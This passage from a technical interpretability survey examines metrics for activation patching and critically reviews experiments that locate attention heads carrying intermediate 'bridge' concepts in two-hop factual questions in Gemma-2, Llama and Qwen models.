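*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) makes a similar case for partial effects. It uses the "John and Mary" task and measures patches by the same formula as the variation, except that it calculates a score for each prompt and then averages the scores. The paper argues that a component that consistently scores about 50% matters even if it almost never changes the answer, because three such components together would change the answer reliably.

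### Probability and the full distribution

Equal changes in a token's logit can produce very unequal changes in its probability. Adding 2 to the logit multiplies the token's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, if the other logits stay the same. This raises a probability of 1% to about 7% and one of 50% to about 88%, but it raises one of 99% by less than one percentage point. Two heads that contribute equally to the logit can therefore have very different effects on probability, depending on the token's starting probability.

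The log-probability corrects this when the probability is low. Going from 1% to 7% raises it by 1.9, close to the 2 logits the head added, but adding 2 logits at 99% raises it by less than 0.01. The log-probability also doesn't distinguish a patch that raises the answer's logit from one that lowers the logits of all its competitors.

Heimersheim and Nanda show how much the choice of metric matters with a series of patches in GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps near layer 15 and barely changes at other layers. Its probability jumps near layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly, and flattens after layer 18. Someone who looked only at ranks would therefore name a different layer as decisive than someone who looked only at probabilities.

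Probability also has a floor at zero, so measuring it can miss heads that work against an answer. GPT-2 small has two "negative name movers", heads that lower the logit of the right name in the "John and Mary" task. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. After they changed the second "John", the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than that. One of the negative heads lowered it by 0.022, just short of the 0.027 needed. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005, and neither head was detected using probability, though both were detected using the logit difference.

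The same would happen in the capital puzzles. Ottawa has almost no probability in the unpatched Sydney run, so a head that suppresses it further can barely lower that probability. Reciprocal rank would also miss the effect, since a fall from 1,000th place to 10,000th changes it by less than 0.001.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues proposed that GPT models retrieve a fact mainly in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda re-examined this in 2023 by patching MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at every position. They added up the effects at the last subject token and divided them by the effects at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing words, the ratio was 4.33 by probability but only 1.22 by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the two measures disagreed about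 which tokens mattered more. Much of the 4.33 ratio, which seemed to support a sharply localised store of facts, therefore came from the choice of measure.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider probability less prone than the logit difference to false positives from a broken model, because flattened logits spread probability over the whole vocabulary and leave little for any one answer. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a probability difference, $p_{\text{Canberra}} - p_{\text{Ottawa}}$ in the present example, beside the logit difference. The probability difference always lies between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare. It also stays close to zero when both capitals have a probability below 0.1%, where even a lead of 3 logits matters little.

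All these measures follow one or two chosen answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the entire output with that of a reference run:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{ref}}(t) \ln \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and grows as $P$ gives less probability to tokens that are likely in the reference run. In a denoising experiment, the reference is the clean run, and a patch's effect is how much it reduces the divergence. For the bridge experiment, a suitable reference would be an ordinary capital prompt that keeps the receiving prompt's examples but ends in Oshawa. A patch that carried only the country should bring the whole output close to that run, while one that suppressed the answer Canberra would not.

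Because of this breadth, KL divergence also picks up changes unrelated to the question, such as a shift in the probability of a line break. It can become infinite too, when a computer rounds a very small probability down to zero, even though softmax never produces an exact zero in theory. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports this problem for the small model Pythia-160M. The paper leaves KL out of its main results, though its experiments with KL led to much the same conclusions.

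### From one prompt to many

Averaging can obscure differences between prompts. If a patch turns an 8-logit lead for Canberra into a 10-logit lead for Ottawa on half of the prompts and does nothing on the other half, the average difference is −1 and the variation is 1.125, the same as if patch A had worked on every prompt. The head might carry the country only for well-known cities, and the average would not show this.

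Measured scores show the same gap between the average and the typical prompt. One patch in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* scored 111.5% on average, but the model named the other person on only 45.1% of the prompts. The paper takes an average above 100% to mean that the patch changes the model's preference more often than not, but large effects on some prompts can raise the average above 100%, the point where the two names tie.

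The order of averaging and dividing also matters. The variation averages the differences over all prompts before dividing. Some studies divide first, which makes the result unstable when the model starts with little preference. For example, if a patch lowers the leads on two prompts, 8 and 0.1 logits, by 2 each, the separate scores are 0.25 and 20, which average just over 10. Averaging first gives 0.49. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) avoids such extremes by dropping prompt pairs with small denominators, which removed 27 of 256 pairs in one task. The remaining result applies only to prompts on which the model had a clear preference, so readers need to know how many pairs were dropped.

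Average reciprocal ranks are hard to interpret because first places dominate them. If a patch moves Ottawa to first place on one prompt and 1,000th on nine others, its average is 0.101. A patch that moves Ottawa to tenth place on all ten prompts has nearly the same average, 0.1, even though it has a moderate effect every time and the first patch fails on nine prompts.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement* instead reports percentiles of the reciprocal rank across prompts. In one of the Gemma experiments, the 27th percentile is 0.1, so about 27% of the prompts have a reciprocal rank of 0.1 or less and the other 73% have a higher one. A reciprocal rank of 0.1 means tenth place, so the patch put the type-corrected answer in the top ten for at least 73% of the prompts. Reaching 0.1 at a lower percentile is therefore a better result. If a patch reached it only at the 41st percentile, the answer would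 be in the top ten for about 59% of the prompts.

The percentile doesn't show how badly the patch failed on the remaining prompts, where the answer might rank 11th or 11,000th. The share is also uncertain, since a result of 73% from 100 independent prompts has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

Scores based on logits also vary with the sample of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured this for whole circuits by repeatedly drawing two random samples from the same 200 test prompts and comparing their scores. In the median case, 95% of the gaps due to chance were smaller than 5.6 percentage points. The figure for single heads will differ, but a lead of two or three points over the next head is unlikely to mean much without a similar check.

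### Evidence to report together

Establishing that a head supplies the country takes more than one number. A convincing report gives the logits of Canberra and Ottawa separately, before and after the patch, so readers can see which changed. It also gives Ottawa's rank, to show whether its logit rose enough to compete with the rest of the vocabulary. A histogram or several percentiles show how the logits and rank vary across prompts, and the report describes what the failures have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that calculating extra measures takes little compute compared with running the model. They trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, but in the bridge experiment a disagreement between the logit difference and the rank may be the only sign that a patch has only done damage.

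Controls show how much of each change is due to the content of the patch. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* replaces the patched value with a random vector of the same length. If a random vector lowered Canberra as much as the output from the Oshawa prompt did, the drop would not be evidence of a bridge concept. A less disruptive control for the capital puzzles would take the head's output from a telephone-code prompt about another Australian city. Because the country is the same, Canberra should keep its lead, and any loss would measure the effect of moving an output between two kinds of prompt.

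Even a large effect that passes these controls may come from a process that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* found a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that scored 46.7% when patched, although replacing the layer's entire activation scored −8%. The partial patch had created an unusual combination of values and opened a pathway that is normally dormant. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, looks for such cases by measuring how far a patched value $a$ lies from the values seen in ordinary runs:

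$$\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is their mean and $\Sigma$ their covariance. The library flags distances above 2 by default. Taken literally, that threshold is far too strict for a head in Gemma-2-27B, whose ordinary 128-number outputs would typically lie about $\sqrt{128} \approx 11$ from the mean. Unpatched runs can provide a more realistic threshold. The check is also more useful in the layers after the patched head, because the patched-in output comes from an ordinary run and only its combination with the rest of the Sydney prompt is unusual.

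## The Gemma 2 experiment that located bridge-concept heads

Guan Zhe Hong, Bhavya Vasudeva and four colleagues at Purdue University, the University of Southern California and Google Research searched for bridge-concept heads in Gemma-2-27B. They posted *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* as a preprint in June 2025, and ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published a rewritten version in 2026. In the preprint's abstract, they claim evidence for "highly localized structures in the model". In the ICLR abstract, they omit that phrase and conclude only that small and large models can disentangle latent concepts and use them. The main patching figures are the same in both versions, according to a summary of the ICLR version on the website Paper Notes. The more detailed results come from the preprint.

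### Six kinds of puzzle

Each puzzle starts from a city, a university or a famous landmark, and the answer is either the capital or the calling code of its country, so there are six types. A university-to-code prompt might contain the pair "Nagoya University, 81." The dataset covers more than 40 countries, with at least ten cities, ten universities and ten landmarks for each. Most experiments use prompts with 20 solved examples before the final item, and each patching experiment uses at least 100 prompts.

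Hong and colleagues got the raw lists from ChatGPT, then corrected and extended them by hand. They removed the city or region that ChatGPT sometimes added to a landmark's name, so that a landmark puzzle would not turn into a city puzzle. They could not do the same for universities, since the city is part of names like "University of California, Berkeley".

The six types of puzzle test whether a head carries the country and nothing more specific. Such a head should contribute much the same thing whether the prompt ends in Oshawa, a Canadian university or Niagara Falls, and whether the answer should be Ottawa or 1. Its output should therefore still work when transferred from one type of puzzle to another.

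### An answer that is right for neither prompt

In one of the preprint's examples, the donor prompt is "EPFL, 41. … University of Tokyo," and its right answer is 81. The receiving prompt is "Okinawa, Tokyo. … Chicago," and its right answer is Washington. In the experiment, only the type-corrected answer, Tokyo, counts as a success.

Because the donor asks for a calling code, the effect of the patch should depend on what the head carries:

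| What the patched head carries | Answer the patch should favour |
|---|---|
| The country, Japan | Tokyo |
| The donor's finished answer | 81 |
| The kind of answer the donor asks for | 1, the US calling code |
| Nothing that differs between the prompts | Washington, as before |

This reasoning assumes that the donor run doesn't contain "Tokyo" as well. A model asked for Japan's calling code might also give some weight to Japan's capital, and the patch could then transfer the capital directly. To check this, Hong and colleagues ran the puzzles without patching and compared the model's confidence in the right type of answer with its confidence in the wrong type for the same country. The model gave the wrong type negligible confidence, clearly less than it gave the right type.

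The check covers only the model's final output. A model could compute both Tokyo and 81 in its middle layers, discard Tokyo later, and still pass. Later layers might also turn a calling code back into a country, since 81 belongs only to Japan. Patching alone can't rule out either possibility, so the contents of the heads' outputs matter too.

The Tokyo example is also weak because the name "University of Tokyo" contains the answer, so a head that copied part of the name could raise Tokyo's logit without representing Japan. Such copying can't explain the results in general, because transfers from city puzzles work about as well as transfers from university puzzles, and the city puzzles use only cities that are not capitals.

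The other weakness is that Tokyo already appears in the receiving prompt, as the answer for Okinawa. If the 20 examples are drawn at random from 40 countries, the type-corrected capital will be among their answers about $1 - (39/40)^{20} \approx 40\%$ of the time. In those cases a later head could use "Japan" to find the Okinawa example and copy its answer, so the model would still be using the country but wouldn't be recalling the capital from its parameters. The preprint doesn't report these cases separately.

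### Heads 30 and 31 of layer 24

Hong and colleagues patched the heads two at a time at the last position and ranked the pairs by logit-difference variation. A few pairs scored highly across different combinations of puzzles, and heads 30 and 31 of layer 24, about halfway through the network, had the largest effect. In transfers from university-to-code puzzles to city-to-capital puzzles, patching this pair put the type-corrected capital in the model's top ten on at least 73% of prompts and in first place on more than 40%. Without the patch, the same capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands, so the patch raised the corrected answer as well as weakening the original one.

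This is a large effect for a small intervention. The patch replaces only 256 numbers, 128 for each head, at one position in one layer, while the rest of the prompt still indicates a different country.

A second pair, heads 22 and 23 of layer 35, also had a strong effect. Some of the other experiments patch both pairs together, and their success rates are lower:

| Donor puzzle | Receiving puzzle | Layers of the patched pairs | Type-corrected capital in top ten |
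|---|---|---|---|
| University to code | City to capital | 24 | about 73% |
| University to code | Landmark to capital | 24 | about 69% |
| City to code | Landmark to capital | 24 | about 66% |
| City to code | University to capital | 24 and 35 | about 64% |
| Landmark to code | University to capital | 24 and 35 | about 59% |

If each experiment used only about 100 prompts, the order of neighbouring rows means little. The two experiments with university puzzles as the receiver have the lowest rates even though they patch twice as many heads. University names may give the model extra clues to the original country that bypass the patched heads, but the preprint doesn't test this.

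Depending on the puzzle, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the prompts stay outside the top ten. Some of these failures may have nothing to do with the heads. If the model can't tell which country a university is in, its run on the donor prompt contains no correct country to transfer. In other cases, unpatched heads may still supply the receiving prompt's country, or the model may link the place directly to the capital. How much of the behaviour the two pairs explain depends on which of these causes produced the failures, and the success rates don't distinguish between them.

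The successes also depend on the rest of the model. During a patched run, the examples still establish that the answer should be a capital, and the later layers still turn a country into its capital. The experiment shows that the pair's output can redirect the answer when everything else works normally. The preprint doesn't report ablating everything except these heads, or removing them to measure how much accuracy falls. Its phrase "highly sparse circuit" refers to the small number of heads with strong patching effects, which is weaker than showing that those heads are enough for the task.

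The search also covered only the last token position, so the heads that the preprint calls "bridge-resolving" may only relay a country that the model had already computed at the place-name tokens.

Hong and colleagues also ran the transfers in the other direction, from capital puzzles to calling-code puzzles. With city-to-capital donors and university-to-code receivers, patching both pairs put the type-corrected code first about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for capitals, but a calling code is probably an easier target. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and the preprint's formulas assign one logit to each answer, which suggests that the researchers scored only the first token. If so, the target is one of nine digits, since no country's calling code starts with zero. The codes for France, Italy and Spain all start with 3, so a patch that supplied the wrong one of these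 countries would still count as a success. A place in the top ten would then mean very little, and even first place would be weaker evidence than for a capital.

### Multiplying the patched value

Some transfers worked better when Hong and colleagues multiplied the donor's value by a constant before inserting it:

$$z_{\text{patched}} = c \, z_{\text{donor}}, \qquad c \in \{1,\ 1.5,\ 2,\ 4\}$$

Where the constant helped, the best value was usually around 2. The constant made little difference in transfers from city-to-capital puzzles to landmark or university codes. In transfers from university-to-capital to city-to-code puzzles, the type-corrected answer came first about 50% of the time with a constant of 2, but slightly more than 40% with a constant of 4. In transfers from university-to-capital to landmark-to-code puzzles, results got worse when the constant exceeded 1.5.

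If these two pairs were the only source of the country, their ordinary output should be enough. Since doubling it helps, other parts of the network may still favour the original country. In an invented example, if the unpatched components put Rome 3 logits ahead of Ottawa and the patched heads contribute $2c$ logits in Ottawa's favour, Rome stays ahead by 1 logit with $c = 1$, and Ottawa leads by 1 with $c = 2$. Doubling could also help because the donor's signal is weaker than usual, for example if calling-code puzzles produce a slightly different version of the country vector. The preprint doesn't try to separate these explanations.

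Gemma's design plausibly explains the decline at 4. The model rescales the combined output of all the heads in a layer before adding it to the residual stream. Once the patched pair dominates this output, a larger constant barely increases the pair's contribution and mainly shrinks those of the other heads.

The results with a constant above 1 show that the vector for a country can steer the model when it is strong enough. The results with a constant of 1 are a better guide to the heads' normal role, because the inserted value is one the model produced on an ordinary prompt.

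### What the outputs have in common

To find out what the layer-24 pair carries, Hong and colleagues compared its outputs on different prompts using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Hong and colleagues used 120 prompts that ended in places in Italy or Spain, ten for each combination of country and puzzle type. They fixed only the country of the final place and chose the countries in the solved examples at random. The pair's outputs formed two clear groups, one for each country, regardless of puzzle type.

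The similarity of the heads' outputs across all these prompts fits a representation of the country much better than the alternatives that patching left open. If the heads carried a finished answer, their outputs for Italian capital puzzles and Italian code puzzles should differ, because one answer is Rome and the other is 39. If they only copied the name of the place, a city, a university and a landmark in Italy should give quite different outputs.

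The comparison alone doesn't show that the model uses this representation, and it covers only two countries. The heads might carry something correlated with the country, such as its language, instead of the country itself. The patching results make that less likely as a general explanation, because they cover more than 40 countries and the type-corrected answer must be a particular capital. Knowing that a country is Spanish-speaking isn't enough to choose between Madrid and Buenos Aires. Success rates for each country, or a count of how often the patched model names a neighbouring country's capital, would test this more directly.

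### How more examples change the effect

Hong and colleagues repeated the measurements with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 20 solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy and the effect of patching both generally rose with the number of examples. With two examples, the type-corrected answer ranked around 1,000th or worse after patching on about 30% of prompts. With 20 examples in the university-to-city transfer, it ranked in the top ten on about 73% of prompts.

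As the number of examples grew, the heads' outputs for the same country also clustered more tightly, and the similarity between outputs for different countries fell towards 0.2. According to the Paper Notes summary, the ICLR version describes different countries' vectors as nearly at right angles, meaning a similarity close to 0.

But with very few examples, the outputs already differed noticeably by country, even though patching them had little effect. The model seems to need fewer examples to make the country available at the last position than to use it reliably. An AND gate would behave this way. Two pairs such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris." may not be enough to establish that a capital should follow, and the gate would then have only one of its two inputs, "Canada".

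The preprint interprets the trend as the two-step route becoming more dominant. The measurements support the narrower conclusion that changing these heads' outputs affects the answer more when there are more examples. A direct link from Oshawa to Ottawa could also become stronger as examples are added. Showing dominance would require measuring both routes at each number of examples.

### From a country to its capital

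Once "Canada" is at the last position, the model still has to produce Ottawa rather than the calling code 1. To find heads that represent the kind of answer, Hong and colleagues now used two prompts with the same landmarks in the same order, but paired them with capitals in one and calling codes in the other. Since the countries matched throughout, patching a head that carried only the country would have no effect.

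The heads with the strongest effects were mostly in deeper layers than the bridge heads. Their outputs formed one group for capitals and another for calling codes, and varied little with the type of place or its country. Hong and colleagues call them output-concept heads. They lacked the time and computing power to test more than landmark puzzles, so there is less evidence for these heads than for the bridge heads.

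A further comparison used prompts with shuffled answers, so that each place was paired with an unrelated capital or code. These prompts have no correct solution and indicate only that some capital, or some code, should come next. The output-concept heads responded to them much as they did to the real puzzles. The heads therefore seem to represent that the answer should be a capital, rather than the capital of any particular country.

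The evidence doesn't support the claim in the preprint's introduction that the deeper heads produce the concrete answer from the country. If a head's output barely changes between Italy and Spain, it can't be what produces Rome in one case and Madrid in the other. Some other part of the model must combine the country with the request for a capital.

One possibility is that the effects of two vectors simply add. A vector for Canada could raise the logits of Ottawa, Toronto and other Canadian words, and a vector for "capital" could raise those of Ottawa, Rome and Canberra. Ottawa would get both increases and end up with the highest logit, without any component having looked up Canada's capital. Another possibility is that an MLP layer responds to the two vectors together and writes "Ottawa" into the residual stream.

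Hong and colleagues also patched the MLP layers at the last position and found weaker effects than for the attention heads. The MLP layers with noticeable effects came after layer 24, and their outputs differed mainly by the kind of answer, not by country. They conclude that the MLP layers play little part in supplying the bridge concept.

That conclusion is reasonable for the bridge, but the experiment provides little evidence about the next step. The answers to the donor prompts were calling codes. An MLP layer that turns "Canada" and "capital" into "Ottawa" would have received "Canada" and "calling code" during the donor run, so its saved output would favour 1. Patching that output into a capital puzzle would not raise Ottawa, however important the layer normally is. Using a different type of answer in the donor prompt helps to isolate heads that carry the country, but it also prevents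 the experiment from detecting a component that produces the capital. A donor prompt whose answer is another country's capital would be better suited to finding one. According to the Paper Notes summary, the ICLR version says that deeper heads and MLP layers together turn the bridge into an answer.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* used patching between prompts in a translation task to make a similar separation, between a word's meaning and the language of the output. Patching could change either one without changing the other. The output language was present at an earlier layer than the concept to translate, whereas in Gemma's puzzles the strongest heads for the kind of answer mostly come after the main bridge heads. Models evidently don't handle the two parts of an answer in the same order in every task.

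### Companies as the bridge

The geography results might depend on some peculiarity of countries, so Hong and colleagues built a smaller set of puzzles around 36 well-known companies. The puzzles link products, founders and headquarters cities through an unstated company, which is the bridge. For example, suppose the donor prompt asks for a product and ends in "Bill Gates", while the receiving prompt asks for a headquarters city and ends in "iPhone". The type-corrected answer would be Redmond, where Microsoft is based. The researchers removed products whose names contain the company's name, which ruled out most banks and payment cards.

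With 16 examples, the model gave the right founder for 73.5% of products and the right headquarters city for 80.7% of products and 88.6% of founders. Some errors may come from the answer key, which lists only one headquarters per company, sometimes a former one. The facts are also more obscure than the location of a city, and texts often mention a product such as Gatorade without naming its owner, PepsiCo.

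Six pairs of heads had the strongest effects: one in layer 22, two in layer 24, two in layer 28 and one in layer 35. Together they make up 0.8% of the model's heads. Their outputs differed by company, but each pair separated the companies less clearly than the main geography pair separated Italy from Spain. The computation seems to be spread over more heads for companies than for geography.

The six include both of the main geography pairs, so "country heads" would be too narrow a name for these. They may carry whichever associated item the task requires, or they may copy many facts about the last-named thing, from which later layers select the relevant ones. Under both accounts, patching would transfer a country in one task and a company in the other. To distinguish them, an experimenter could test whether the pair's output for a landmark also transfers facts that the puzzle doesn't need,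 such as who built it.

### A smaller model and other prompt formats

Hong and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B on the geography puzzles with 20 examples. Its accuracy varied widely:

| Starting point | Capital | Calling code |
|---|---|---|
| City | 71.7% | 47.5% |
| University | 25.8% | 57.5% |
| Landmark | 66.7% | 23.3% |

The researchers tried one transfer, from university-to-code to city-to-capital puzzles. Two pairs of heads in layers 15 and 22 stood out, but their effects were much weaker than those of the heads in the larger model, and their outputs separated Italy from Spain less cleanly. The preprint suggests that larger models have more specialised components for handling concepts, and that the small model's noisy representation of the bridge probably explains its lower accuracy.

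The accuracies don't fit that explanation well. For universities, the small model gets the calling code right more than twice as often as the capital, even though both answers require the same country. For landmarks, it does far better on capitals than on codes. A poor representation of the country should hurt both kinds of answer, so much of the difficulty must arise elsewhere, perhaps in combining the country with the request or in shortcuts that exist for only some pairs of facts. The comparison also covers only two models, so it can't show whether size itself makes the difference.

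All the puzzles are in English and use the same layout of pairs separated by commas and full stops. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give a reason to test other layouts. They studied function vectors, which are compact task representations built from attention-head outputs. These vectors causally drive a model's performance on the task, but those extracted for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles. A vector can therefore have a strong causal effect in one format without being the model's general representation of the concept.

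The transfers in Gemma change the type of place and the kind of answer, but never the layout. This is still a harder test than patching between puzzles of one type. According to the Paper Notes summary, the ICLR version also includes a small trial, without thorough quantitative evaluation, in which inserting concept vectors into open-ended text steered it towards the chosen country and kept it fluent. Repeating the patching experiment with a donor that names the city in an ordinary sentence, such as a question about its calling code, would test more directly whether the same heads carry the country outside the puzzles.

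## Other methods for finding heads that carry the bridge

The Gemma search needs pairs of puzzles that share a layout but ask for different kinds of answer, which are easy to make for cities but harder to make for ordinary questions. Other researchers have looked for the bridge by comparing how much a head matters for different questions, or by separately measuring its effects on the bridge and on the final answer. Some have patched the model's whole representation of the bridge instead of individual heads, so these methods don't all measure the same thing.

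### Comparing a question with its two halves

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, started from ordinary two-hop questions and split each one into its parts:

- Two-hop: "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?"
- First hop: "What is the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?"
- Second hop: "What is the capital of Canada?"

A head that supplies the bridge should matter for the first two questions on this list, because the model has to work out "Canada" to answer them. It should matter less for the last one, which names Canada.

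To measure how much a head matters, they imagined multiplying its output by a number $m_h$, normally 1, and calculated how steeply the model's loss $L$ changes as $m_h$ moves away from 1:

$$I_h = \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h} \right|_{m_h = 1}$$

The loss here is the negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. One forward and one backward run give this estimate for every head at once. Kim and colleagues then converted the values into z-scores, which count how many standard deviations a head lies above or below the average head, and combined them:

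$$S(h) = z_{\text{first hop}}(h) + z_{\text{two-hop}}(h) - z_{\text{second hop}}(h)$$

They did this in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which have 5,120 heads each. Heads that scored near the top in all five languages (the top 10% in Llama, the top 13% in Qwen) became candidates for a "general" pool, giving 191 candidates in Llama and 175 in Qwen. They then used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of prompts, to narrow the pools to 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen, or 1.4% and 0.8% of each model's heads.

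Ablating a whole general pool at once raised the loss on two-hop questions by between 0.84 and 2.07, depending on the model and language, while ablating random heads from the same layers raised it by at most 0.053. A rise of 2.07 divides the probability of the right answer by about eight, and a rise of 0.053 lowers it by about 5%.

Kim and colleagues also express these results as multiples of the effect of random heads, ranging from 39 to 89, but these multiples are a poor guide to the size of the rise. Qwen in Spanish had the smallest rise (0.84) but the highest multiple, because random heads had almost no effect there. Llama in Korean had the largest rise and the lowest multiple.

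The general heads clearly matter for two-hop questions, but it is less clear that they carry the bridge, because the formula doesn't cancel out heads that matter for every kind of question. For example, a head that lies 3 standard deviations above average on all three questions, perhaps because it attends to the instruction to answer briefly, scores 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. A second head also scores 3 if it lies 1.5 above average on the two questions that require working out "Canada" and exactly at the average on the one that names it, though this head, unlike the first, behaves as a bridge head should.

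Doubling the weight on the second hop would fix this, since the all-purpose head would then score 0 and the other would stay at 3. Kim and colleagues tested that variant in an appendix. Its ranking of the heads had a correlation of only 0.39 with the original ranking, and its candidate pools kept only 27–28% of the original general candidates. Ranking heads by the two-hop question alone gave a correlation of 0.96. They argue that the other two terms are still useful because they narrow the candidates to heads specific to chaining, and the terms do shrink Llama's pool from 305 to 191. But a formula that removes general importance selects mostly different heads, which casts doubt on whether the original formula had isolated chaining.

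The questions also differ in more than the bridge. Stephen Harper's name appears in the first-hop and two-hop questions but not in the second-hop one, so a head that only copies his name to the end of the prompt would score high. Ablating that head would also hurt two-hop answers. A head that moves "Canada" to the last position might do so whether the model worked out the country or read it in the question. The formula would then lower that head's score for being useful on the second hop.

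### Reading a hidden state as text

Kim and colleagues did check for the bridge directly, but only in the pools of heads that they assigned to a single language. They used a technique that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, developed for turning a model's internal values into text:

1. Run the model on the question and save the residual stream at one layer and position.
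2. Start a run on a separate prompt that contains short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends in a placeholder, "x".
3. At a chosen layer, replace the value at the placeholder with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue the text.

If the model goes on to write "Canada: Canada is a country in North America", the saved value was probably related to Canada, because nothing else from the original question can reach the new text. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers that run after the patch can add information the saved value didn't contain. For example, a value that held only "Stephen Harper" might lead the model to write that he was prime minister of Canada, which would count as a success in a search of the text for "Canada".

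One of the successes that Kim and colleagues print seems to be a case of this. The question is who founded the developer of Windows Update, so the bridge is Microsoft. Qwen's continuation describes a Samsung computer running Windows XP Pro, then mentions that Microsoft created Windows XP Pro. The saved value may have held only "Windows". In three of the eight printed examples, the subject and the bridge also share a surname: Mark and Margaret Thatcher, Elsa and Albert Einstein, James Sirius and Harry Potter. A value that held only the surname could easily have led the model to the most famous person with that name.

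Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this kind of read-out on knowledge the reading model already has, such as a country's currency. Using Patchscopes on Llama 3.1 8B, they got the right answer 38% of the time on average, compared with 64% when they gave the same model the original text and no internal values. With Ministral 8B the figures were 27% and 68%. So a benchmark of this kind can't show that the read-out finds anything beyond the identity of the input. In a further experiment they gave the reading model knowledge that the other model lacked, and the reading model made up answers from its own knowledge. When a model reads its own hidden states, both sources contain the same knowledge, so we can't tell from the text whether "Microsoft" came from the hidden states or from the model doing the reading.

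Familiar associations can even override what the saved value holds. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took the hidden state for "broccoli" from a sentence that called it purple, inserted it into a new prompt, and asked the model whether the item was green or purple. The model tended to answer green. Across four models, the read-outs were on average 18.84% less faithful for objects with a strong usual colour than for others. In two-hop questions the familiar association is often the bridge itself, as with Windows and Microsoft, so the same bias would tend to produce false successes.

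Even a genuine success can indicate only that the bridge is present in the saved hidden state, not which head put it there. That state contains the output of every head in its layer, along with whatever earlier layers wrote.

The pass mark was also low, since a head qualified if the bridge appeared in at least one of five trials. If an irrelevant hidden state produced the bridge by accident in 10% of trials (an invented rate), it would pass about 41% of the time. Kim and colleagues counted how many heads would survive stricter rules:

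| Language pool | Llama: 1 of 5 | Llama: 3 of 5 | Llama: 5 of 5 | Qwen: 1 of 5 | Qwen: 3 of 5 | Qwen: 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 8 | 1 | 0 | 87 | 49 | 10 |
| Chinese | 11 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Japanese | 31 | 13 | 1 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Spanish | 9 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 10 | 0 |

They take the collapse in Llama to mean that it spreads the bridge over many heads that carry it intermittently, but accidental passes would produce the same pattern. They also defend the low pass mark by arguing that every head had already survived ablation, a harder causal test. That defence is weaker because the read-out cut Llama's Korean pool from 114 heads to 8, so it largely decided which heads ended up on the list.

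The 70 and 42 general heads were never tested with the read-out, so the claim that they carry the bridge, rather than something else that two-hop questions require, depends on the scoring formula.

### Turning the heads up

Kim and colleagues also tested the heads by amplification, multiplying their outputs by up to 2. They collected questions that a model answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language, then amplified the general heads during the failing run. Like the multiplied patches in the Gemma experiment, this strengthens a signal, but the signal comes from the failing run itself rather than from a donor.

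At the highest setting, amplifying the general heads corrected 51.7% of Llama's failures in Japanese and an average of 45.3% across the four languages. Qwen's average was 25.3%, with a low of 12% in Japanese. Amplifying random heads from the same layers corrected 10.2% in Llama and 5.4% in Qwen. Some of the corrected failures were probably near-ties that almost any disturbance could reverse, but the general heads corrected more than four times as many failures as the random ones in both models.

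The language-specific heads had a weaker effect. Kim and colleagues tried them on all failures in a language, including questions that the model also got wrong in English, and corrected between 4.8% and 17.2% of them. Random sets of heads of the same size corrected 1.6% to 4%.

Kim and colleagues found that the size of the general heads' outputs on failures was within about 1% of their size on successes. This counts against the explanation that the failing runs had too weak a signal for the bridge and that amplification restored it. The heads may have carried the right country at normal strength but been outweighed by other components that promoted a wrong one. Their outputs may also have pointed in a somewhat different direction, which a measurement of size can't detect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and leave the comparison of directions to later work, though their conclusion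 still describes the circuit as "underweighted".

Amplification also makes some right answers wrong. In a mixed set of 200 right and 200 wrong answers, doubling the general heads' outputs in Llama corrected 90 wrong answers and made 22 right ones wrong. At those rates, it would lower overall accuracy if the model already answered more than about 80% of the questions correctly. In Qwen, amplification corrected 57 answers and made 24 wrong, which puts the break-even point at about 70%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, moved by at most 2.1 percentage points, so general ability suffered little.

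Amplification gives weaker evidence about the bridge than patching from a donor. Doubling a head's output strengthens everything in it, including any information about the subject's name, the kind of answer or the language of the reply. A patch from a question about an Australian would show whether the same heads can change the answer from Ottawa to Canberra. That change would be much harder to explain if their output contained no information about the country.

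### Do different languages use the same heads?

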